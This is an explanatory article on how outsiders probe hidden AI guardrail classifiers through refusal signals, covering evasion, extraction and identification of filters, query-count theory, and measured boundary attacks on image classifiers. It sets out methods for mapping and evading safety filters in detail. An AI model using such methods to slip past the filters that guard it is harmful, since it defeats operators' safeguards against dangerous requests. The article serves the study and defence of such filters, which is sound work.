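# Black-box probing of hidden AI safeguards through refusal and error signals

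## What a hidden filter is and what an outsider can observe

Black-box probing of AI safeguards means sending inputs to an AI service and inferring from its responses how it decides what to block. Companies that sell access to language models (programs that write text in reply to text) often run a second program that reads requests, answers or both, and either lets them through or flags them. Researchers call this program a guardrail or a safety classifier, but "filter" is a plainer word. Operators may describe a filter's general design, but they usually keep its parameters and exact cut-off for flagging secret, so users can learn about it mainly from how the service behaves.

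People probed hidden filters before there were chatbots. A spammer can open an account with an email provider, send test messages to it and note which ones land in the junk folder. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalized this kind of experiment as a problem in which an adversary can see how a classifier labels any input and wants to find a good input that passes without using too many queries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines query access as the ability to submit queries to a model and receive its predictions, whether as bare labels or confidence numbers. A black-box attacker has query access and almost no other knowledge of the system.

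### The path of a request

*Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarded service in which an input filter checks a user's question before the main model receives it. If the filter flags the question, the service returns a refusal and the main model never runs. Otherwise the main model writes an answer, or declines because its developer trained it to decline such requests. An output filter then checks the response and withholds it if it breaks the rules. Some output filters edit the text instead. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists masking words and substituting passages among the usual operations. A user who gets an edited answer may never notice that a filter acted.

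*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complex production system, the filters that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One component, the exchange classifier, first reads the question alone, then reads the answer together with the question, batch by batch, while the main model is still writing. It can therefore flag a reply halfway through. To save money, a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger, more expensive one. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached this second stage. If the stronger classifier finds no problem, the user gets an ordinary answer and, apart from timing, no sign that the first classifier flagged the exchange.

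The user sees only the result, which may be an answer, a refusal, an answer that stops partway, or a fallback, meaning a reply from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when Claude Fable 5's biology filter fires, Claude Opus 5 takes over the request. Whether the user can recognise a fallback depends on the operator. Anthropic's interface for developers names the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, while other services return other signals or none.

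Yao and his co-authors write what the outsider receives as *g(f(x))*, where *x* is the request, *f* is the main model and *g* is the filter on its output. The outsider never sees *f(x)* or *g* separately.

### A toy filter

Real filters are neural networks with many parameters, but two numbers and a straight line are enough to explain the basic concepts. Lowd and Meek define a linear classifier as a set of weights, one for each input feature, and a threshold. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and flags the input if the sum exceeds the threshold.

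Take a filter that rates each request on two features from 0 to 10. Feature *a* measures how closely the request concerns a dangerous subject, and feature *b* how much practical instruction it asks for. The score is

*s* = 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*,

and the filter flags anything with a score above 5. A request rated (8, 7) scores 7.6, and the filter flags it. A request rated (3, 4) scores 3.4 and passes. On a sheet of graph paper the points where the score equals exactly 5 form a straight line, and that line is the decision boundary.

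The toy filter makes both false positive and false negative errors. A historian's question about how doctors eradicated smallpox might rate (9, 1), because the subject is dangerous but the question has almost no practical content. It scores 5.8, so the filter flags a harmless input, which is a false positive. A request for detailed instructions that barely names its subject might rate (2, 9). It scores 4.8 and passes, which is a false negative if its purpose was harmful. Raising the threshold to 6 lets the historian's question through, but also lets through more harmful requests. Lowering it to 4.5 catches the second request, but flags more harmless questions. No threshold corrects both errors, because the slope of the line gives the historian's question the higher score.

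Operators tend to choose the threshold from the other end, by deciding how many refusals they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. (These are flag rates. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate is lower still.)

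Operators also change what their filters block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very probably harmless. In August 2026, after rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. An outsider's earlier map of the filter's boundary would then have been out of date.

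How quickly an outsider can draw such a map depends on whether the service returns the score or only the verdict. With scores, an outsider can work out each weight in the toy filter by changing one feature a little and seeing how far the score moves. With only verdicts, most small changes have no visible effect. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes a way around this for image classifiers. The method starts from a known input, picks a direction, and searches along it by repeated halving for the point where the verdict flips. The distance to that point usually changes smoothly as the direction changes, even though the verdict changes abruptly.

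In the toy case, an outsider can start from the flagged request (8, 7) and lower one feature at a time. Lowering *a* alone flips the verdict at 3.67, a distance of 4.33, and lowering *b* alone flips it at 0.5, a distance of 6.5. The second distance is 1.5 times the first, which equals the ratio of the weights, 0.6 to 0.4, so the outsider has recovered the relative importance of the two features from yes-or-no answers. The outsider can never recover the actual scores this way because, as Lowd and Meek point out for linear classifiers generally, multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict.

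Lowd and Meek assumed an adversary who can query any combination of features, and acknowledged that this was an idealisation. A real outsider can only send text, which the filter turns into features by a process the outsider cannot see.

### Evasion, extraction and identification

Outsiders who probe a filter may want quite different things from it.

Evasion means finding an input that the filter should flag but lets through, and that still serves the attacker's purpose. Lowd and Meek therefore gave their adversary a cost function that measures how far an input has drifted from the one the adversary wanted to send. In their spam example, every change to the ideal sales pitch makes it sell less, and deleting the product's name hurts more than deleting most other words. With language models, disguising a request can similarly make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect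 for two disguises that had got past an earlier generation of filters. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly when asked plainly, and 49% and 32.3% under the two disguises. An attacker can therefore get past a filter and still be left with a much worse assistant, although the gap between the two disguises suggests that some degrade answers much less than others.

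Extraction means building a copy, or surrogate, that gives the same verdicts as the hidden filter. In the toy case, the copy is the line itself. Yao and colleagues give two motives for extraction. One is theft, since a well-tuned filter is worth money and its rules may be confidential. The other is reconnaissance, in which an attacker searches a good copy for weak spots without the operator seeing. Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as a violation of a system's integrity and extraction as a compromise of its privacy, but reconnaissance links the two, because an attacker can use a stolen copy to practice evasion.

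Identification is the more modest aim of finding out which product a service uses. Yang and colleagues define it as deciding whether a service uses a given filter or an adapted version of it. Suppose the toy filter has one competitor, which swaps the weights and flags a request when 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* exceeds 5. The toy filter scores the historian's question 5.8 and flags it, while the competitor scores it 4.2 and lets it pass. An outsider who already knows how both filters work can therefore learn the entire boundary from the response to this one harmless question.

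Identifying a hidden filter is useful because many filters are public. Yang and colleagues note that LlamaGuard3, a filter whose parameters anyone can download, was downloaded 335,571 times from one popular repository in March 2025. If an operator installs such a filter without disclosing it, an outsider who correctly guesses which one it is can download it and examine every parameter. Identification is much less useful against a filter that a company trained from scratch and never released.

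### A stretch of the boundary or all of it

For an outsider, mapping a hidden filter can mean either finding where its boundary runs near one particular input or learning the whole boundary.

In the toy filter, finding part of the boundary is enough to work out the rest, because the boundary is a straight line. An outsider who has found the two crossings near (8, 7) can extend the line through them and predict the verdict on every request. If the boundary is curved, a crossing in one place gives little information about the boundary elsewhere. With hundreds of features, most of the space also remains untested.

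An attacker can evade some filters without learning their full boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) proves this for filters whose flagged or permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The attacker can find an input that passes the filter and is nearly as close as possible to the one they want to send, while the filter's behavior remains unknown over much of the input space. This search takes a manageable number of queries, whereas learning the full boundary of a general convex region takes a number that grows exponentially with the number of features. An operator could therefore truthfully report that nobody has reverse-engineered its filter while attackers are evading it.

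Extraction falls somewhere between the two. A surrogate is useful if it agrees with the original on the sort of input people send, and nobody checks other inputs. Yao and colleagues tested their surrogates on held-out prompts from the same two collections that supplied the training data. High agreement on those prompts is information about the filter, but a surrogate may differ from the original on requests unlike those in the collections.

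### Refusals by the model and verdicts by the filter

All of this assumes that the outsider can tell when the filter has fired. That is harder with language models than it was with spam filters, because the main model also refuses requests.

A filter is a separate program that scores a piece of text and compares the score with a threshold. A refusal is text that the model itself writes because its training made refusals likely in reply to certain requests. The two mechanisms have little in common, but they look alike from outside because both respond to the same subjects and a service can show the same apology for either. Yang and colleagues use the same symbol for both in their formal description, since the outsider receives the same thing.

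An answer shows that the filters and the model all let the request through, while a refusal shows only that at least one of them did not. An outsider who treats every refusal as a query flagged by the filter therefore maps the combined boundary of everything the filters and the model refuse, and may mistake the model's boundary for the filter's.

The size of the error depends on the requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports automated tests that used advanced attempts to trick a model past its training. Claude alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and the system with filters refused more than 95%. If the model's own refusals stayed constant, about 85% of the guarded system's refusals came from the filters. The proportions might well be reversed for undisguised requests, which a model's training handles best.

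Some services remove this ambiguity for developers. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the Claude API returns a machine-readable marker when a filter intervenes, an error code when an input check fails, and ordinary text when the model itself refuses. Developers can tell these cases apart, but customers of an app built on the API see only what the app's maker chooses to display. Anthropic's own documentation blurs the distinction between the filter and the model in one quick-reference table, in *Stop reasons and fallback*, which explains the filter's marker with the words "Claude declined to respond."

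Where no marker exists, outsiders can use harmless text to tell a filter's refusals from the model's. If a particular filter wrongly flags an innocuous passage that the model would have no reason to refuse, a refusal of that passage points to the filter. Yang and colleagues build their identification test on such false positives.

### What plays the part of the key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Computer security practitioners have since broadly adopted this rule, and they disparagingly call the opposite approach security through obscurity. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that a defender may keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace after a leak and an adversary cannot extract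 it by querying the system.

It is hard to find a part of a filter that is both difficult to extract and easy to replace. The general design does not have to be secret, and Anthropic does not treat it that way. Cunningham and colleagues published how the stages fit together, which models they adapted and how they set the thresholds. The remaining candidates for secrecy are the threshold's value and the trained parameters. An operator can replace a threshold in seconds, but the halving search finds where the verdict flips, and changing the value increases either false positives or missed harm. Parameters are harder to extract in full but much slower to replace. Anthropic took several weeks to revise the Fable 5 biology filter with new rules, expert comments and new training data.

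A cipher's key is arbitrary, so it can be replaced with a random string unrelated to the old one. A replacement filter must still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so its boundary will be in much the same place as the old one, and an input that evaded the old filter by a wide margin may evade the new one too. Each verdict also reveals a little about where the boundary is, whereas a good cipher's output reveals nothing usable about its key. A filter cannot avoid revealing this information while still doing its job.

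Several researchers have tried to give classifiers a real secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) describes an image classifier built around a secret component, and assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe every output. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes another keyed design and acknowledges that an attacker with access to one protected system can still find evading inputs by watching what goes in and what comes out, though those inputs no longer work on a system with a different key. A camera maker could therefore give each bank its own key to stop a break at one from spreading to the others, but separate keys for every cheap camera in a mass market would be impractical. A chatbot service that runs a single filter for all its users has, in effect,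 one key for everybody, so a break found by one user can spread to the rest.

Fresh randomness does better by Carlini and colleagues' standard. If the toy filter drew a slightly different threshold for each request, a single verdict near the line would be unreliable, and publishing the distribution would not violate the principle. A fixed random offset would be useless because an outsider could measure it once and subtract it. Even with fresh draws, an outsider can average out the noise by repeating a query enough times, so the randomness only increases the number of queries needed to map each point.

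Plain concealment works in a similar way. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) concludes that hiding the internal signals an attacker would follow makes attacks harder, but that an attacker who adapts can get around such defences. Unlike Kerckhoffs's cipher clerks, a filter's operator receives every question an attacker sends, and can log the questions, look for patterns and stop answering.

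## What theory says about the number of queries

### Counting the answers

Each verdict is a yes or a no, so an outsider who sends *q* requests can get back at most 2^*q* sequences of verdicts, and each sequence can single out at most one filter. Telling *N* possible filters apart therefore takes at least log₂ *N* verdicts in the worst case. Ten verdicts can separate at most 1,024 filters, and twenty can separate at most about a million. Choosing the requests at random doesn't remove this limit. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) derives a limit for ordinary computers to compare with its quantum methods. It treats a randomized learner as a mixture of fixed decision trees, each with at most 2^*q* endings, and the bound still holds after averaging over the trees.

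Replies that carry more information lower the minimum number of queries. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies filters that can also answer "abstain". A three-way reply carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so thirteen replies could be enough to identify one filter among a million. Scores can carry far more. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Amazon's prediction service returned confidence values with 16 significant digits, which leaves room for more than 50 bits in a single reply.

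Predictable replies carry much less than one bit. Suppose an outsider sends ordinary chatbot traffic to a filter that flags 0.1% of it, the rate to which Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their filters. The outsider can predict nearly every verdict, so the average verdict carries only about 0.011 bits. At that rate, identifying one filter among a million possibilities takes at least about 1,750 requests. The halving search is more efficient because the outsider picks each question so that either answer is about equally likely.

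Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, extend this bookkeeping to language models, where the reply may include text, probabilities or visible reasoning. To identify one of *K* equally likely secrets, an attacker needs roughly log₂ *K* divided by the number of bits that each reply leaks about the secret. In their tests on seven language models, doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries that adaptive attacks needed. (Their headline formula puts the tolerated error rate where the number of secrets should be, and it can't hold in general. One truthful reply settles a coin toss with no error at all, while the formula demands ever more queries as the tolerated error shrinks.)

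The counting bound is a minimum, and some filters can take far more queries to identify. For example, there are 1,000 possible filters that flag exactly one of 1,000 inputs, so the bound is ten queries. But each "not flagged" result rules out only one filter, so an unlucky outsider needs 999. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses a filter of this kind, which flags a short interval somewhere on a line, as an example of something hard to learn even when the learner can query any point. A filter with a single threshold on the same line is easy to learn, because a query in the middle of the remaining range always rules out half of the possibilities.

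### A linear filter with ten features

Linear filters are among the easy ones. Take a filter with ten features, each running from 0 to 10, that flags a request when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀ > *T*.

A linear filter with ten features has eleven unknowns, the ten weights and the threshold *T*. Suppose the service returns an exact score equal to the weighted sum minus the threshold. Each reply is then a linear equation in the unknowns, and eleven independent equations determine them all. The simplest choice is to send one input with every feature at zero, which returns −*T*, and ten inputs that each set one feature to 1 and the rest to zero. The first of these ten returns *w*₁ − *T*, and adding *T* gives *w*₁. No query depends on an earlier reply, so the outsider can send all eleven at once.

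Real services rarely return this raw score. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, converts it into a probability between 0 and 1, but the conversion function is public and anyone can invert it. If a service returned only the weighted sum, without subtracting the threshold, the outsider would get the weights from ten queries and need about ten more verdicts to locate *T*.

With verdicts alone, the outsider has to find points on the boundary by halving, and ten queries shrink the interval between a flagged input and a passing one to 1/1,024 of its starting length. In ten dimensions a flat boundary is fixed by ten points in general position, just as two points fixed the line in the toy filter. Ten searches of ten queries make 100, and the outsider then knows where the boundary crosses each search line to about one part in a thousand. (The error in the weights can be larger if the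 ten points lie close together.)

This number of verdicts is close to the minimum. Each of the ten crossings can fall in any of 1,024 places, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ distinguishable filters, and by the counting argument, telling them apart takes at least 100 verdicts. Locating each crossing to one part in a million takes only 200 verdicts in total.

The number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features the filter uses. Gaikwad notes that operators increasingly build filters as a simple linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The text filters in Gaikwad's experiments use embeddings of 384 numbers. By the same arithmetic, an outsider who could choose those 384 numbers freely could recover such a filter's boundary from 385 scores or about 3,840 verdicts.

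### Extraction with scores and without

Tramèr and colleagues tested this arithmetic on classifiers they had trained themselves. They assumed that the attacker can send any combination of features and either knows the type of model or can guess it from a short list. For classifiers with two possible answers, equation-solving took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. At Google's minimum price at the time, such an attack would have cost less than ten cents.

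They then removed the scores. The resulting averages, with the share of test inputs on which copy and original agreed, were these:

| Model to be copied | Queries with scores | Queries with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two answers | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Linear, several answers | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99.2%) |

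Withholding the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries needed by 20 to 100, but the attacks still worked. The 827 queries in the first row come from adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a rough copy, queries the inputs on which the copy is least certain, and trains again. Lowd and Meek's search method needed about 2,050 queries for the same two-answer models, or 50 for each unknown. That is five times the figure in the ten-feature example, but the method produced the most accurate copies when the attacker could make that many queries.

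Rounding the scores was a weak defense. Keeping four or five decimal places did not affect the equation-solving attack, and even with two or three, the attack far outperformed any that used only verdicts.

### Evading a linear filter

An attacker who only wants one request to pass has less to learn. Lowd and Meek let this attacker choose queries freely and assume the attacker knows the features, one flagged input and one passing input. Their cost function adds up the changes to each feature, weighted by how much the attacker minds each change.

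For features that vary continuously, they prove that an attacker can get as close as desired to the passing input whose changes the attacker minds least, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker starts from the flagged input and changes one feature at a time toward a known passing one until the verdict flips, then measures the other weights relative to that of the feature that flipped it. The attacker then needs to change only one feature, the one with the highest weight relative to how much the attacker minds changing it. In the toy filter, an attacker who wants (8, 7) and minds both changes equally should lower *a* by a little over 4.33, because lowering *b* would take 6.5. If the attacker minded changing *a* twice as much, lowering *b* would be better.

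Features that are either present or absent, such as words in an email, are harder to probe because they have no range of values to halve. Lowd and Meek prove that in this case even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known. Evasion is still easy if the attacker counts every change equally. The attacker starts from a passing version of the message, then undoes changes one at a time or replaces two with one, keeping each step only if the message still passes. When no such step works, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes could replace two of the attacker's, and the attacker would have found that swap.

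Lowd and Meek tested this attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters had almost 290,000 features, and the simulated spammer could change only words from a fixed list. With the 1,000 most common English words, the median attack took about 10,000 queries against one filter and 25,000 against the other, and ended with 12 and 34 changed words respectively. More than half of the attacks came within 17% of the best possible disguise. The typical attack took far fewer queries than the filter had weights, although the worst case on the same word list took 656,000. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not start because the spammer never found a first pair of messages that differed in a single feature and got different verdicts. The query counts exclude these runs.

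### Evading a curved boundary

Nelson and colleagues keep most of these assumptions but allow curved boundaries, as long as either the flagged region or the passing region is convex. They also assume that the filter is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same input.

Suppose the flagged region is convex and the attacker wants a disguise with the smallest total change, summed across features. The attacker picks a total and applies all of it to one feature at a time, once upward and once downward. With ten features, that makes twenty test inputs. If the filter flags all twenty, convexity means it also flags everything between them, so every disguise with that total change or less fails. If any input passes, the attacker has a working disguise and can try a smaller total. Each round narrows the range that contains the smallest total change needed to evade the filter.

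An attacker who knows that a disguise of cost 1 fails and one of cost 100 works can get within 10% of the lowest possible cost in six rounds. This takes at most 120 queries with ten features and 1,200 with a hundred. Nelson and his co-authors also prove that in the worst case any method needs at least as many queries as there are features, so a better method could reduce these worst-case totals by at most a factor of 12.

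Learning the whole boundary can take far more queries than evasion. A cube has 1,024 corners in ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ in a hundred. Slicing off any selection of them leaves a convex shape, and a query near one corner gives no information about the others, so learning the exact shape would require querying near every corner. An evader can ignore the corners because the shortest way out of the region runs along one of the axes.

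The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is the straight-line distance from the original input, the attacker can no longer rely on the axes, and Nelson and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. For a hundred features, their formula gives a worst-case minimum of about 1.3 million queries, even if the attacker accepts a disguise twice as costly as the best one. For a disguise within 10% of the best cost, the minimum exceeds 10³⁷.

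A polynomial number of queries can still be large. When the passing region is the convex one, the number of queries their method needs grows as the fifth power of the number of features. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 queries for ten features and ten billion for a hundred.

### Why one gap costs less than the whole boundary

After any series of queries, many different filters are still consistent with the answers. Someone copying the filter has to keep querying until the remaining candidates agree almost everywhere. An evader can stop once one good input passes under all the remaining candidates, however much they disagree elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues describe this difference, which explains why the evader in the cube can ignore 10³⁰ corners.

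The number of queries an attacker saves by searching for an evasion instead of copying the filter depends on the shape of the boundary. For a ten-feature linear filter, a version of the evasion search that uses only half the directions takes at most 60 queries under the assumptions above, while 100 are enough to reconstruct the whole boundary. An attacker might as well copy this filter, because the copy works for every later request without more queries, whereas the evasion search starts again with each new request.

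Evasion can be the hard part when few inputs pass the filter. Lowd and Meek describe a filter over yes-or-no features that lets only two inputs through. An attacker who knows one of them may want the other because it is closer to their goal, but can find it only by luck or by trying every input. With 30 features, there are about a billion inputs. A filter that blocked everything except a short list of approved requests would be similar, but it would work poorly for a general chatbot.

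A partial copy can also be enough for evasion. Tramèr and colleagues mention concurrent work by Papernot and others, who built copies of neural networks that matched the originals only about 80% of the time. They found that inputs designed to fool the copy usually fooled the original too.

Copying and evading require different information, so a reply that hinders one attacker can help the other. Gaikwad illustrates this with a fraud filter that scores transactions on a single risk feature and may answer "review needed" for 30% of them. If the filter reserves that answer for transactions close to its threshold, an evader who knows the threshold can never get a confirmed acceptance near it. If it gives the answer at random, 70% of the evader's near-threshold attempts still get a real verdict. But reserving the answer for transactions near the threshold also helps an attacker who doesn't know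 where the threshold is, because "review needed" then signals that it is close.

Under Gaikwad's formulas, copying a filter takes about *d* × log(1/*ε*) queries when abstentions mark the boundary and, in the worst case, about *d*/*ε* when they are random. *d* measures the complexity of the family of filters, and *ε* is the share of inputs on which the copy may be wrong. With *d* = 10 and *ε* = 1%, and ignoring constants, that is roughly 66 queries versus 1,000. The advantage disappears for many simple filters. With a single feature, Gaikwad acknowledges, an ordinary binary search on the verdicts does equally well under either abstention rule.

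### Neural networks

Theorists have precise results for linear filters and a few other simple families. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that for many kinds of model nobody has yet worked out bounds on the queries needed for complete extraction. Wang and Dughmi offer only a conjecture about which infinite families of filters an outsider can learn quickly with freely chosen questions, and they assume noiseless answers. (Noise changes the count, and experiments on defenses measure by how much.)

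The filters that matter here are neural networks. Tramèr and colleagues found that searching near the boundary, which had helped a lot with linear models, gave little benefit over random queries when networks returned only verdicts. Their networks had at most a few thousand parameters. On one with 2,225, the equation-solving attack made a near-perfect copy using five scored queries per parameter. At that rate, copying a filter with a billion parameters would take five billion queries. A copy that only has to agree on the kind of text people really send might need far fewer, but the theorems don't cover that case.

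Cryptographers have attacked the stricter problem of recovering a network's parameters from verdicts alone. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a polynomial-time method. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute that this holds in general. The attack learns the parameters of each neuron by observing it switch on or off as the input changes, but a neuron that is almost always on rarely switches. Ito and his co-authors show that a single such neuron can block the attack, and that observing a switch gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They also propose a way around the obstacle, so the question remains open. Experiments are still small. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests on networks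 such as LeNet-5, a tiny image classifier from the 1990s.

### Text instead of numbers

Every search described so far needs inputs at exact positions, such as the midpoint between a flagged request and a passing one, but two sentences have no obvious midpoint. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that working backward from desired features to a real email is generally difficult. An outsider who knows which public language model produces a filter's embeddings can compute the 384 numbers for any sentence, but still has to find a sentence that produces the numbers the search needs.

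In pool-based learning, the more restricted setting, the learner gets a fixed collection of examples and may only choose which ones to ask about. Wang and Dughmi show that this restriction can matter a lot even for a linear filter with two features. If the examples lie along a curve that bulges outward, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. A learner confined to those examples may have to check them one by one, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/*ε*. A learner who may ask about any point on the plane can use binary search and needs only about log(1/*ε*) questions.

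Learning a filter from a pool takes especially many queries when the filter flags very little. According to *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), a linear filter with *d* features can require about *d*/*p* verdicts, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where *p* is the share of examples in the rarer class. With ten features and a filter that flags 0.1% of the examples, that is 10,000 verdicts, compared with 100 for the free searches. This worst case assumes the learner has no idea where the flagged examples lie, but an outsider usually knows what subject a filter guards and can collect texts about it.

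Someone probing a text filter is somewhere between these two positions, since people can write new sentences at will but can't place them exactly. There is little evidence on how many more queries this limitation requires. Tramèr and colleagues tested a mild version of it, in which the service converted categories such as a person's occupation into numbers before classifying them. The Lowd and Meek search doesn't work in that setting, but adaptive retraining produced copies about as accurate as before. Converting a category into a number is far simpler than converting a paragraph into an embedding.

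### Filters that change

The proofs by Lowd and Meek and by Nelson and colleagues assume that the filter does not change. Lowd and Meek listed frequently retrained filters among their open questions in 2005, and Nelson and colleagues later asked whether evasion is feasible against a filter that adapts while the attacker queries it.

If the operator changes a filter in the middle of a halving search, the search can give a wrong answer with no sign of error. Suppose an outsider has narrowed a crossing to between 4 and 5 when the operator moves it to 6. Every later verdict comes out the same way, and the search settles on 5. An extra query that repeats an early one can expose the change. For a filter as simple as the ten-feature one, starting over takes only 100 verdicts, so an operator would gain little by retraining every few weeks unless its query limits made 100 verdicts hard to collect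 in that time.

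## Measured query costs on image classifiers

Images suit boundary searches better than sentences do. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in these experiments, has three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. An attacker can set each number separately and find the midpoint between two images by averaging them.

Many of the experiments attack ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public image collection. The attacker takes a photograph that the network labels correctly and looks for a nearly identical one that gets a different label. The network is not a safeguard, but the task has the same form as evading one if the original label counts as flagged and every other label as allowed. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) count queries this way in *Evading Black-box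 Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, and the older experiments fit the same scheme.

"Nearly identical" has two usual meanings. The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. For a photograph of this size, a straight-line distance of 10 means that a typical colour value changes by about 6.6 of its 255 brightness levels. The largest-change distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 means that no value changes by more than 8 levels. Query counts measured under the two definitions can't be compared with each other.

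### Following a score downhill

A score-based attack estimates the gradient, a list of how fast the score would change if each input value rose slightly. Anyone with the network's parameters can calculate the gradient directly, but an outsider has to estimate it from queries. The obvious way is to change one value at a time, as with the toy filter. Nudging each value once up and once down takes 301,056 queries for an ImageNet photograph, and the attacker needs a new gradient after each step.

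*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) presents a cheaper method, which nudges all the values at once in a random direction. The attacker draws a list of random numbers *u* as long as the image, adds a small multiple of it to the image *x*, subtracts the same multiple from *x*, and sends both versions. The difference between the two scores shows how steeply the score rises along *u*. After *n* such pairs the attacker combines the results, in the form that *Output Randomization* (2021) gives:

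*g* = (1/2*n*σ) × [(*s*(*x* + σ*u*₁) − *s*(*x* − σ*u*₁))*u*₁ + … + (*s*(*x* + σ*u*ₙ) − *s*(*x* − σ*u*ₙ))*u*ₙ]

Here *s* is the score and σ sets the size of the nudge. The average weights each direction by how steeply the score rises along it, with almost no weight where the score barely moves.

The toy filter, with its score of 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, shows this at work. Take the flagged request (8, 7) with σ = 0.1 and the directions (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Along the first, the scores are 7.68 and 7.52, so the slope is 0.16 divided by 0.2, or 0.8. Along the second, the slope is 0.1. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (0.375, 0.25). The first number is 1.5 times the second, exactly like the filter's weights. (The match is exact only because these two directions are perpendicular and equally long. Random directions would give an approximation.)

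The attacker then takes a step that lowers the score and repeats the process. In the usual version, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) describes, every pixel value changes by the same small amount, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down. If a value moves beyond the permitted distance, the attacker moves it back to the limit.

Score-based attacks normally start from the original image, which the classifier flags, and move gradually toward the boundary, so nearly every query before they reach it is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues call these attacks blatantly non-stealthy for this reason, and also doubt that a security system would return the scores they need.

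### Following the boundary with verdicts alone

Small changes to a flagged image rarely get it past the classifier, so the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) starts with an image that already passes, such as random coloured noise. It then moves that image toward the flagged one while checking that it still passes.

At each step, the attacker first makes a small random change that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then moves it slightly closer. If the result passes, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise goes back and tries another random change. When about half of the same-distance changes pass, the boundary is roughly flat at that scale and the steps are short enough. When far fewer pass, the attacker shortens the steps.

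The final images were about as close to the originals as those that attackers with full access to the network could find. On ResNet-50, the typical change was smaller than one leading full-access attack achieved and slightly larger than another's. The search took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, over 20 images, before it stopped improving. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, reliably finding small changes takes over 100,000 queries.

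Brendel and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that leaves almost no usable gradient. A standard gradient-based attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack still worked. Compared with undistilled networks, it needed changes of nearly the same size on handwritten digits and a little over twice as large on small photographs, where they were still tiny. Distillation had hidden the gradient that leads to the decision boundary but had hardly moved the boundary.

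They then tried two commercial services from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave their attack only the top label. It succeeded on the five images they show for each service. Most of these took far larger changes than were needed to fool the laboratory networks, and some ended up with slightly visible noise.

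### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards random changes that the classifier flags, so it gains little information from them. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the flagged changes, which are as informative as passing ones about which way the boundary faces.

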